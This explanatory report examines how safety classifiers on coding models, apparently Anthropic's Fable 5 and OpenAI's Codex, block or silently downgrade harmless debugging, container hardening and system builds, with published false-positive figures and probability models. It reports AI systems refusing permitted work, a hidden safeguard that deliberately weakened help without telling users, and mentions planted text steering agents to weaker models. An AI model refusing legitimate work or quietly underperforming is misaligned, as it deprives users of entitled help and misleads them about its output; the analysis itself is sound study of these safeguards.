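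Earlier requests can also cause a delay. If an account has recently sent many requests that OpenAI's systems classify as risky, the additional checks can temporarily apply to everything it sends to Sol and Terra. A programmer who spent Monday testing the security of her own server might find her agent waiting for a safety check at every step of its work on a calendar app on Tuesday. New risky requests extend the period, so OpenAI gives no fixed length for it.

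On OpenAI's API, the consequences can extend beyond one programmer's account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary loss of access to a model once suspicious traffic passes certain thresholds. Requests then return the error code "cyber_policy". If a company labels its traffic with an identifier for each end user, OpenAI can restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If it doesn't, the whole organisation may lose access. In that case, an agent hardening a server for one team could stop the runs of every other team that uses the same model. A company that believes OpenAI has made a mistake can ask OpenAI's support staff to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

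OpenAI runs an additional check on each request from customers whose data it doesn't retain, and an error from this check can arrive in the middle of a streamed answer. These customers' harnesses need to handle half-finished output, as they would with Anthropic.

### When Codex changed models without telling everyone

In February 2026, OpenAI moved flagged Codex accounts from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. The agent kept working, so long runs weren't stopped or delayed and didn't visibly fail.

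At first, few users would have seen a notice, because only the latest test version of Codex's command-line program displayed one. OpenAI promised the same for its other Codex products within days. Until then, other users had to notice the change themselves. In a forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), an anonymous user described an agent that suddenly became slower and felt different one afternoon. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 had produced the answer. According to a follow-up comment, the problem returned even after the user had verified their identity with OpenAI.

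This single anonymous log records which model answered, which is better evidence of a switch than a feeling that the agent has got worse. It can't establish how widespread the switching was or why it happened here. Some of the flags that month reportedly came from a bug in OpenAI's system that wrongly marked accounts for suspected cyber abuse, which OpenAI then fixed. Users couldn't tell whether a flag was caused by that bug, was an ordinary false positive, or was the classifier's intended response to dual-use work.

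On OpenAI's forum, a user in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" that locked people out. A silent change of model causes another problem in a long run, because nothing in the finished code shows where the stronger model stopped and the weaker one began. If the code has a bug, the programmer may blame the prompt, the project or GPT-5.3-Codex, which may not have written that part.

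Rerouting was still possible in November 2026, when OpenAI said that users, including those with verified access, might see a message about a fallback model.

### The dispute over safeguards that users couldn't see

Anthropic had a similar argument with its users in June 2026, but this time it had chosen to hide the safeguard. It disclosed in the system card for Fable 5 that the model would detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models, the most advanced models of the kind Anthropic sells. The model would then be less effective on those requests without telling the user. An engineer working on training software for such a model could therefore receive deliberately weaker help and have no reason to suspect it.

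In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) described a "huge outcry" over this policy. By June 11, two days after the model's release, Anthropic had told the magazine WIRED that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would fall back openly, and the API would return a reason.

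Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. People can learn about a visible safeguard's boundary by seeing which requests get through, so it has to be robust before release, which takes time. Anthropic thought it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, and so release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

Visible blocks do teach attackers something, but they also inform honest users. An engineer who gets a notice can switch models, report a mistake or do that part by hand. If her agent quietly does worse instead, she may spend days looking for the fault in her own work, and the fault is harder to find in a long run because later steps build on the weakened ones. Users also couldn't check Anthropic's claim about false positives, because the people affected wouldn't have known to complain.

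Anthropic's apology concerned only Fable 5's safeguards for frontier AI development, though some blogs have wrongly read it as an admission that all of the model's safeguards were invisible at launch. Anthropic's developer account described the new behaviour as the same as that of the existing cybersecurity and biology safeguards. The launch-day guide by Bricken and colleagues also lists visible blocks for offensive cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but not for frontier AI development. A programmer whose container work triggered the cybersecurity classifier that week would have got a notice in Claude Code, or a refusal marked "cyber" on the API.

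Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category altogether. A visible safeguard also does not guarantee that every user sees it. Claude Code displays a notice itself, but a company that builds its own product on the API has to pass the information on to its users. When the API sends a later request straight to the fallback model, the response does not contain the marker for a switch, because no switch took place during that request. The model name and the usage record still show that the fallback model answered. If the product's developer ignores both, the user may believe that Fable wrote all of the code.

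## Why do ordinary build, debugging and hardening tasks set it off?

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers sometimes block debugging, patching or firewall configuration, although Anthropic doesn't intend them to. This happens partly because of the work itself, partly because of how cautiously companies set the classifiers, and partly because of how much text an agent collects during a run.

### Defence and attack use the same commands

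An administrator auditing a server lists its user accounts, open ports and running services, and so does an intruder who has just broken in. The commands and their output can be identical. The difference is who owns the server, which may not be clear from the text.

Public bug reports in Codex's issue tracker describe blocks on routine system administration (issue #19738) and on maintenance of a code project on the user's own machine (issue #28015). Vaughan (2026) collected these and several similar complaints in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*. He argues that the classifier reacts to combinations of words such as "token" and "authorization" and does not account for whose system the user is working on. By his account, a request to fix a signature check in one's own code scores much like a request to bypass that check in someone else's.

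Vaughan gives no scores to support this. The simple version of his theory also contradicts OpenAI's description of the GPT-5.6 safeguards, in which a second model judges the content after a fast classifier recognises the topic. The bug reports are better evidence that blocks happen during ordinary work than of why they happen.

Vaughan also describes a problem with Guardian, which automatically reviews the Codex agent's actions and is therefore closer to a permission check than a safeguard classifier. On July 9, 2026, a new version of Codex's command-line program changed Guardian's instructions. According to Vaughan, Guardian then misclassified ordinary uploads of code to users' own private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later. The release note he quotes confirms a "prompting regression" but doesn't mention uploads. The mistake is easy to understand,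 because backing up code and stealing it both involve copying files to another machine.

Claude users have reported similar problems. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), cybersecurity veteran Matt Suiche complained that Fable 5 treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work and switched to the weaker model. He said the safeguard seemed "keyword based". According to it-daily, the problem particularly affected low-level work in C, C++ and Rust, and words such as "unsafe" or "hook" in a project's files could cause a switch.

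"Unsafe" and "hook" both have ordinary technical meanings. In Rust, "unsafe" marks code where the programmer, instead of the compiler, must ensure that the program uses memory correctly. In Windows programming, a hook is a function that intercepts events such as key presses. Spyware uses hooks to record passwords, but plenty of harmless programs use them too.

Anthropic's classifiers are trained models, not lists of forbidden words. A trained model can still give too much weight to a word that appeared often in its harmful examples, which makes it look much like a keyword filter from the outside. Users' guesses about which words trigger the classifiers are unreliable, though. In *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5*, Osmani lists harmless requests that went to Opus, including code with a variable named "DNA" and a calculator for clinical-trial statistics. He also writes that any text containing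 the letters "bio" was enough, but his example, "dependency", doesn't contain them.

Defenders sometimes have to describe an attack in detail to understand it. A developer writing for AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code to explain the installation script of a malicious software package, including which credentials it looked for and where it sent them. Claude Code blocked the request, which the developer reconstructed from memory for the article. Anthropic classes this kind of analysis as benign in its list for Fable 5, but the block came before that model's release.

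### The safety margin reaches into debugging

Some false blocks are a deliberate result of the safety margin. They can affect debugging, as with the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July 2026 after the Amazon researchers' bypass.

The researchers prompted Fable 5 to find flaws in software. Anthropic described the results as routine defensive work, but the new classifier blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases. Programmers also debug by searching code for a flaw and then running something that demonstrates it. A classifier that blocks nearly every use of the researchers' technique will probably block some debugging too, as Anthropic has acknowledged.

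The margin can change after a model's release, so a task that worked last week can fail this week even though the user has changed nothing. In June, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers to respond to new threats. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that security researchers had found Claude Code blocking tasks that had worked days earlier. Their work included exploit development, which Anthropic later listed among the uses it intends to block for Fable 5, so the blocks weren't necessarily mistakes by the company's standards.

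Osmani suspected that the export-control review had made Fable's safeguards more sensitive. That fits the cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic tightened before the model returned. It doesn't explain his biology examples as well, because Anthropic was already blocking nearly all biology queries when it launched the model.

A case from November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a mistaken block from an intended one. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an Estonian engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to his own product. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and he agreed to it. A safeguard then stopped the work. Anthropic's benign list includes fixing a vulnerability that someone has already identified, so by his account this was a clear false block.

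However, the post includes no log, exact request or model version. The engineer switched to an open model, GLM 5.3, which he says "proved that the issue is there" before helping to fix it. He also writes that he needs to know whether published attack code can be adapted for use against his services. If Claude was trying to prove the flaw by exploiting it, the classifier may have fired on that step, which Anthropic intends to block, although he would still have been securing his own product.

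### Text that the user never typed

What an agent reads can trigger a block even when the user's instructions are harmless. Kaplan set out to demonstrate this in *A PDF Picked My Model* (July 2026). He told Claude Code to use Fable and asked it to summarise a one-page undergraduate biology handout he had made for the test, but Opus wrote the summary. Opus also answered when he put the same material on a web page and asked the agent to fetch and summarise it.

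This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The file was called "bio-handout.pdf", and Kaplan's typed request mentioned "wet-lab SOPs" (laboratory procedures), so the document wasn't the only text about biology. He doesn't report giving the agent the same request with an unrelated document. His company, Origin, also sells software that monitors such switches.

Ten days after Kaplan published his test, Anthropic announced a looser biology classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing, so the handout might pass today. Anthropic's help page confirms the general point, so Kaplan's test is useful mainly as an illustration.

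Kaplan's everyday experience may be more relevant to long runs. He works in cybersecurity, and his coding agents start by searching notes that include his research history. He writes that it feels as if he can barely use Fable. He also warns that an outsider could push an agent onto a weaker model by placing suspicious text where the agent will read it.

A single command can bring in a lot of such text. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (yurukusa, 2026) summarises issue #61185 from Claude Code's tracker, in which a user was running routine audit commands on a system and one of them printed a 17,000-line blocklist. A blocklist is a defensive tool, but its entries are things somebody wants to keep out, so thousands of them at once could plausibly look like material for an attack. The summary doesn't show that this output alone caused the block.

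Some of the text the classifier reads is there before the user types anything. In issue #66657, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus on the first turn of nearly every session. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes his report that this happened even when he typed only "hello!". At that point the agent hadn't opened a file or run a command.

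That rules out the project's files as the trigger, but the first request also includes the harness's instructions and a list of available tools. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, attributes the switch to the names of connected tools and words in the system prompt. This would make sense at an institute that studies diseases, where tools may well have biological names. A computer security worker could have the same problem with a tool named after a vulnerability scanner.

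### Long histories collect suspicious material

According to yurukusa, the classifier becomes more sensitive as security-related text builds up in a session. In the main example, issue #64405, a user was flashing firmware (writing a device's built-in software onto its chips) and working with eFuses, tiny switches that can be set only once. Manufacturers use eFuses, for example, to make a chip accept only approved software. Such a session fills up with mentions of keys, locks and secure booting until, yurukusa argues, even an instruction to flash the remaining boards triggers a block.

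Two other issues in the same collection concern a user who was hardening their own software (#63751) and a session that stayed blocked after the first alarm (#62071). The second problem occurs because the harness resends the session history. According to PiunikaWeb, Tim Becker had the same problem with exploit development when he resumed several sessions and got the same error each time.

Passages that would pass separately may also add up to a block, but this is harder to show. It is plausible because Anthropic designed its exchange classifier to judge an answer together with the conversation before it. But a user blocked on request 300 can't tell whether the earlier 299 contributed or whether the latest file would have been enough on its own. To find out, a researcher would have to score the same final request after histories of different lengths and content, and the issue summaries contain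 no such comparison.

The page also dates from June 3, 2026, six days before Fable 5 was released, so its cases involve the safeguards on earlier models. Its author sells a monthly digest about Claude Code's safety features and may hear mostly from people who run into problems.

Another page by yurukusa, *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, describes a wave of blocks in June 2026 that hit routine database code, a command for checking a project's status and even the message "hi". Yurukusa concludes that the user's vocabulary wasn't responsible. Earlier text could have caused some of these blocks, but others may have been software faults, like the bug that led OpenAI to flag accounts wrongly in February. A programmer who gets a strange block may therefore find nothing in the session that explains it.

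### Hardening a container, step by step

A container is an isolated environment where a program runs with its own files but shares the core of the host machine's operating system. Hardening the container limits the damage an intruder could do after taking over the program.

Suppose a company asks Fable 5.2 to harden the container that runs its online shop. The table matches each step to the closest category in the list Anthropic published for Fable 5 in July 2026. The matches are inferred from the published wording, so the classifiers may behave differently in practice.

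| Step | What the agent does | Closest category | What the list implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the settings and finds that the shop runs with full administrator rights | Benign: general IT administration | Allow |
| 2 | Moves the shop to an ordinary user account and removes privileges it doesn't need | Benign: defensive configuration | Allow |
| 3 | Runs a scanner that compares the installed software with a public list of known flaws | Low-risk dual use: finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow in many cases, but block some as a safety margin |
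| 4 | Reads about the flaws and installs the fixes | Benign: historical vulnerabilities and patching | Allow |
| 5 | Tests that a process in the container can't break out | High-risk dual use: container escapes | Block, at least if the agent attempts a real escape |
| 6 | Goes back to improving the shop's checkout page | Ordinary programming | Allow |

Step 2 is clearly defensive, but an attacker who wants more privileges on a system also has to find out which ones a program has. Anthropic classes gaining privileges as high-risk dual use. The agent is reducing privileges, but a classifier has to distinguish this from gaining them using text that mentions the same accounts and permissions.

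The rule for step 3 has loosened since July, but searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs still go to an Opus model, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The shop's container probably holds many compiled programs, but a scanner that only compares version numbers with a public list doesn't search them for new flaws. The current rule should therefore allow it.

Step 4 consists mostly of reading security bulletins, which typically contain impact analysis and CVEs, the catalogue entries for publicly known vulnerabilities. One practitioner told SecurityBrief UK that terms central to routine defence, including these two, had frequently triggered the fallback in tests of Fable 5. The published excerpts of those tests don't include the prompts, and the tests concern Fable 5, so they can't show how Fable 5.2 would handle this step.

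The agent could carry out step 5 in two ways. It could try something harmless, such as writing a file to a folder outside the container, and confirm that it fails. Or it could run an exploit for a known flaw and see whether it gets out. The exploit is a tougher test of the defences, but it is also an attempted container escape. Anthropic's page on its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved users looser safeguards, lists validating exploits as work that Claude may block.

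A harmless hardening test could look suspicious because a test that succeeds and an attack that fails can leave the same record, in which a process tries to reach the host machine and gets "permission denied". A company's instruction to test its own container makes the purpose clearer, but an attacker could write the same instruction.

By Anthropic's standard, a Fable block at step 2 or 4 is probably a mistake. A block at step 3 may be part of the safety margin, and a block on a real escape attempt at step 5 would be intended. The company can't tell which explanation applies from the notice that a request triggered the cybersecurity safeguards.

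Step 6 has nothing to do with security, but the history still contains the bulletins and the results of the escape test. If the classifier blocks the run at this step, the company may wrongly blame the checkout page code.

### Building a system from source

Building an operating system from source means compiling its parts from their original code instead of installing a finished copy. This work rarely involves attacking anything, but it includes several parts that attackers want to control. The comparison with Anthropic's categories is again an analysis, not a test of the classifiers.

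Compiling the kernel, the core of the operating system, and installing security patches both fit the benign category. Debugging can be less clear-cut, because a kernel crash often comes from a memory error, and the programmer may need a small program that triggers the crash reliably. Someone developing an exploit might start with the same program. Anthropic classes debugging as benign but exploits based on memory corruption as high-risk dual use.

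The bootloader starts the kernel when the machine is switched on. Anthropic's list doesn't mention bootloaders, although work on them could count as debugging or general administration. It does prohibit bootkits, malware that installs itself in the startup process so that it can run before the system's defences. Bootloaders and bootkits run at the same stage, and both may deal with the signature checks that decide which software can start. A classifier therefore has to distinguish repairing a bootloader from improving a bootkit. Anthropic wants to block work on bootkits even when the request is only for debugging.

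Flashing firmware raises a similar problem. Firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system, which helps an attacker stay on a machine. Anthropic prohibits developing malicious hardware-level implants, but updating the firmware on one's own boards is ordinary engineering. Issue #64405 is the closest documented case, but it predates Fable 5 and its published categories.

A build that includes code for AI chips can also trigger a different classifier. Programmers also call the small programs that run on these chips "kernels", though they have little to do with an operating system's kernel. Anthropic's category for frontier language model development includes kernel development for "certain non-standard chips", AI chip design and the infrastructure for training models across many machines. The help page doesn't list the chips, so programmers can't tell from it whether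 their project falls into the category.

Much of this code has uses outside frontier AI development. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 write custom kernels that made seven open-source biology models run up to 2.5 times faster on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and estimated that the improvements would cut computing costs for some analyses by 30–60%. If a laboratory wanted the same improvement on a less common chip, Fable might pass the work to Opus 5, even though the laboratory had no interest in building a language model.

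## How often is harmless work blocked?

Published block rates for Claude Fable 5 range from zero to 100%. They differ partly because they cover different kinds of work and partly because they measure different things. Only some cover work known to be harmless. Nobody appears to have published a rate for building a system from source or for hardening a container.

### Several rates from one run

Suppose the agent that is updating a library overnight needs 500 requests in all. A classifier blocks request 180, and Opus answers that request and all the later ones. Three people could describe this run with three different rates:

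| What they count | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests to Fable that a classifier blocked | 1 of 180 (0.6%) |
| Requests that Opus answered | 321 of 500 (64%) |
| Runs with at least one block | 1 of 1 (100%) |

All three rates are correct. The first is low partly because Fable never received the last 320 requests, some of which a classifier might also have blocked. Bricken and colleagues warn developers against the related mistake of compiling statistics by the model that the harness requested, which credits Fable with work that Opus did.

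Counting blocks per session doesn't show how many sessions are still interrupted. In September 2026, Axios reported that some users of Anthropic's new releases could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. A session that went from five blocks to two would fit that description, but the classifier would still interrupt it. A company could also count the share of users who get at least one block in a month, but that would treat a programmer with one block the same as one with fifty.

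### All traffic or harmless traffic

A false-positive rate has only harmless work in its denominator:

false-positive rate = harmless sessions blocked ÷ all harmless sessions

To calculate it, someone has to decide which sessions were harmless. A company can count its blocks without deciding that, so the share of all sessions blocked is much easier to publish. Here are two invented companies with 10,000 sessions each:

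| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless sessions | 9,900 | 9,600 |
| Harmless sessions blocked | 310 | 20 |
| Misuse sessions | 100 | 400 |
| Misuse sessions blocked | 90 | 380 |
| **Share of all sessions blocked** | **4%** | **4%** |
| **False-positive rate** | **3.1%** | **0.2%** |
| Share of blocks that were false | 78% | 5% |

Both companies could truthfully report that their safeguards trigger in 4% of sessions, even though an honest user of company A would trigger them about fifteen times as often as an honest user of company B.

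### Under 5% of sessions

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the safeguards trigger a fallback in less than 5% of sessions on average. Like the 4% in the table, this figure counts every session with a fallback, whether the user's work was harmful or harmless. Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions were of each kind, so the figure isn't a false-positive rate.

The share of sessions that fell back does limit how high the false-positive rate could be. If 98% of sessions were harmless, the rate per harmless session would be at most about 5.1%, even if every fallback occurred in a harmless session. False blocks were therefore fairly uncommon for the average session on Fable 5 at launch.

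But the figure covers sessions of every kind, including short chats that never come near a forbidden topic, so the rate for long coding runs could be much higher. If long coding runs made up 10% of sessions, close to half of them could have hit a block without pushing the overall share above 5%, provided that the other sessions almost never did. Anthropic gave no breakdown by product, session length or type of work.

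The figure is also old. Anthropic published it as early data on launch day, so the sessions came from before the general release and before July's stricter cybersecurity classifier. The count also can't have included the safeguard against frontier AI development, which then worked without a fallback.

This 5% is a share of sessions. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for Anthropic's weapons classifiers is a share of single queries to a different model, so the two figures can't show whether Fable's safeguards were stricter.

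### 0.03% of traffic

The smallest published figure is for that hidden safeguard against frontier AI development. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Fortune reported the same share of traffic.

The second half of that estimate matters more to the people affected. Suppose the affected organisations send all of the affected traffic. If they are large and together send 1% of all traffic, the safeguard affects 3% of what they send. If they are of average size and together send only 0.1% of all traffic, it affects 30%. A safeguard that affects very little traffic overall can therefore still be a daily nuisance at a company that writes training software.

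The 0.03% figure isn't a false-positive rate either, because it includes requests that Anthropic wanted to affect. It also applies to the hidden version of the safeguard, which lasted only a few days. Anthropic had hidden the safeguard partly to aim it more narrowly, so the visible replacement may catch more than 0.03%. In the revised system card, Anthropic wrote that the new classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research".

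### What the system cards measure

The over-refusal rates in the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 cover only refusals by the model itself, because Anthropic ran the test without the classifiers that it attaches to the model in production. On harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in seven languages, the rate was 0% on the API and 0.34% on Claude.ai. Fable 5 scored 0.01% on the same test on the API, yet its users were often interrupted.

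Another test in the same card comes much closer to measuring how often harmless work is blocked, because it includes only sessions judged harmless. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. It then compared how much of this work each newer model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5 but more than Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

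Anthropic shows the rates in a chart, but its text only ranks them, without giving percentages. Even exact percentages would need careful interpretation, because the sample contains only traffic related to cybersecurity and its block rate should be higher than the rate for programming in general. The rates also depend on a language model's classification of what was defensive, so any errors in that classification would affect them.

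Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives another ranking. As of September 2026, false-positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and frontier AI development. Cybersecurity, the category programmers are most likely to run into, isn't on that list, so its rate must be higher. The page also tells users to expect "high fallback rates" on cybersecurity work, but it gives no numbers for these rates or for the ranking.

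OpenAI has published even less on this question. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless requests than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comparison concerns the model's own responses to deliberately challenging requests. The overview also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal Codex tasks. Those flags concern the model's conduct, and the overview doesn't state how many were mistaken.

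### Harmless exam questions

An outsider can avoid having to sort traffic by sending only plainly harmless requests. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* did this in June 2026 with MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

The test used the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects, 120 in total. A script sent each question to Fable 5 through Claude Code in a separate session and asked for only the letter of the answer. It then sent the same questions to Opus 4.8 as a control. Blocks arrived as error messages, so the script could count them without anyone interpreting the answers.

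| Subject | Fable 5 blocks | Opus 4.8 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| **Total** | **43 of 120 (36%)** | **0 of 120** |

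One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered every question, which rules out the questions and the script as the cause of the blocks and leaves the safeguards on Fable 5.

The overall block rate of 36% depends on which subjects were chosen. It could have been zero with eight subjects like philosophy, or 100% with eight like high-school biology. The rates by subject are more informative, though 15 questions per subject is a small sample. A classifier that blocked 18% of computer security questions would let all 15 through about one time in twenty.

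The author treats the biology blocks as misfires. The questions were harmless, so the blocks were false, but many were probably intended, given how broadly Anthropic blocked biology at launch. The author also warns that Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model, so the numbers apply only to the time of testing. Anthropic loosened the biology classifier in August, so the rates for biology, and perhaps those for medicine, are now out of date.

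The computer security row is the most relevant to programmers, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because an exam question about a security concept involves no files, commands or long history. A one-letter answer also gives the classifier almost no output to score. The author suggests that the cybersecurity classifier may respond more to code and operational content than to concepts, which would fit both these results and the complaints from coding users.

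According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, another testing company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In its own notes on the model, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Vals AI mentions only "a high rate of refusals" on such questions. Harder or more practical questions could explain the gap between these reports and the 0 of 15 result, but we can't check without the list of blocked questions.

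### Coding tasks with a published count

The best figure for agentic coding comes from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. The Fable 5 system card reports that 20.9% of the model's trials hit a safety refusal, after which Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 five times on each task. If it did the same with Fable 5, about 93 of 445 trials switched models.

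Benchmark runs don't attack real systems, so these were all blocks of harmless work. Some of the tasks may still belong to categories that Anthropic means to block. Vals AI lists Terminal-Bench among the tests most affected by refusals, and associates the refusals with biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic published only the total number of blocked trials, 93, and not how they were spread across tasks. If the classifiers stopped about 19 tasks on all five attempts and never blocked the other 70, a programmer could learn which kinds of work to keep away from Fable. If they blocked nearly every task once, any run could fail at any time.

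Vals AI ran the same benchmark on the next model. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 23 of 267 "tasks" (8.6%) needed a fallback. These are presumably three runs of each of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The rate is less than half of Anthropic's figure for Fable 5, but the two testers used different settings, including how much reasoning the model could do, so better classifiers may not explain all of the drop.

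The same page gives a far higher figure for SRE Bench, where 195 of 262 tasks (74%) needed a fallback. SRE here stands for software reverse engineering, though many programmers know it as site reliability engineering, the ordinary work of keeping services running. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, describes a test built from 262 compiled programs that experts had protected with 44 techniques for resisting analysis. We can infer little from the high block rate on these programs about how often web development is blocked.

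ProgramBench is closer to everyday work. The agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write new code that behaves the same way, without tools for recovering the original code. The programs range from small command-line utilities to the database SQLite. Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 score because the task is in a category its cyber classifiers block. A chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100%. A team that has lost the source code for its own program and wants to rebuild it can therefore expect a block on Fable 5, and the block wouldn't be a mistake by Anthropic's standard.

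At the other extreme, Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, reports no blocks. Compagna's employer, the security software company Endor Labs, tested Fable 5 in Claude Code on 200 real vulnerability-fixing tasks during launch week. If the tasks are typical of such work, the true block rate is unlikely to be above about 1.5%. Anthropic also intends for this kind of work not to be blocked.

This result has several limitations. Each task had a 40-minute limit, so the agents had less time to collect suspicious text than they would in an overnight run. At least one task description left out the vulnerability's catalogue number, and the prompts may have contained little security language overall. Compagna's team looked for refusals and flags by inspecting the conversations, but Claude Code recorded switches to Opus in a separate log event, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. If the team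 didn't check that log, it could have missed some switches. The test also came before July's stricter classifier.

Fallback rates on broader collections of tasks fall in between. The same article reports that Fable 5 fell back on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, in an index of ten tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. It gives about 35% for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, but that number is doubtful. If Opus had taken over 35% of the tasks, the pass rates in the article would combine to 21.0%. The article reports a combined rate of 22.0%, which fits a share of about 15%, so the 35% and 15% figures may count different things.

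### Building a system or hardening a container

None of these counts gives a separate rate for system builds or hardened containers. Some existing tests include similar work, so somebody probably has logs that would show the missing rates. FrontierSWE, which Anthropic used to test Fable 5, has 17 very large engineering problems with a limit of 20 hours each, including optimising a production compiler and building a database server on top of SQLite. FrontierCode has 150 smaller tasks, one of which is to harden the browser code of the database tool Prisma. Anthropic reported Fable 5's results on both without stating how many runs fell back to Opus.

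Benchmark scores aren't a reliable way to estimate the share of trials with a fallback. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5's score was about 70% of the way down from Mythos 5's to Opus 4.8's, and that figure is more than three times the actual share of trials with a fallback.

The quickest way to get a better answer would be for Anthropic to publish the Terminal-Bench trials behind its 20.9%, task by task. For builds and hardening, a tester would have to run each task many times and record the following for every run:

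- the exact task, the harness and the date, because the classifiers change
- the number of requests, and the request at which the first block came
- the category of the block and the model that finished the work
- whether a reviewer judged the blocked step to be harmless

A few runs without a block prove little. If 20 container-hardening runs finish without one, the true block rate could still be as high as 14%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a block. That would be hard for a blogger to do, but a company whose agents build software every night has enough runs, and the usage record that Bricken and colleagues describe already shows which model answered each request.

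### The published figures

| Figure | Unit | Model | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | All sessions, harmless or not | Fable 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| About 0.03% | All traffic; estimate for the hidden frontier AI safeguard | Fable 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic, quoted by Willison |
| 43 of 120 (36%) | Harmless exam questions in eight subjects | Fable 5 | June 2026 | *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* |
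| 0 of 15 | Exam questions on computer security | Fable 5 | June 2026 | *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* |
| 0 of 200 | Vulnerability-fixing tasks | Fable 5 | June 2026 | Compagna |
| 20.9% | Terminal-Bench 2.1 trials | Fable 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| 23 of 267 (8.6%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, apparently runs | Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Vals AI |
| 195 of 262 (74%) | Reverse-engineering tasks | Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Vals AI |
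| 100% | Rebuilding programs from compiled files (ProgramBench) | Fable 5 | June 2026 | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| About 8% | Tasks in a mixed index of ten tests | Fable 5 | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis, in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| None found | Building a system from source | Any | – | – |
| None found | Hardening a container | Any | – | – |

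## How does a small block rate become a large risk for a long task?

If a classifier wrongly blocked one request in a thousand, someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day would hardly notice. A coding agent can send a thousand requests in a night, and a single block may stop it.

### The chance of at least one false block

Let p be the chance that a classifier blocks a harmless request. Assume for now that p is the same for every request and that one result doesn't affect the next. One request then gets through with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. In all other cases, the run hits at least one false block:

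chance of at least one false block = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The rates in this table are invented:

| False blocks per request (p) | 50 requests | 500 requests | 2,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 86% |
| 0.04% | 2% | 18% | 55% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 18% |

Cutting p by 60%, from 0.1% to 0.04%, roughly halves the risk for a run of 500 requests. For a run of 2,000 requests, the risk only falls from 86% to 55%. To keep the risk below 1% over 2,000 requests, the classifier would have to wrongly block no more than about one request in 200,000.

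*AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested a guard model, a classifier that judges each of an agent's actions before the agent carries it out. On one set of tests, the four-billion-parameter version blocked at most 1.8% of safe steps, and its other scores imply a rate of about 1.2%. The laboratory's collection of long runs averages 49 tool calls. Over 49 calls, a rate of 1.2% gives a 45% chance of at least one false block. On a harder set of tests, the guard blocked up to 12.1% of safe steps, and at that rate almost every run of 49 calls would have at least one false block.

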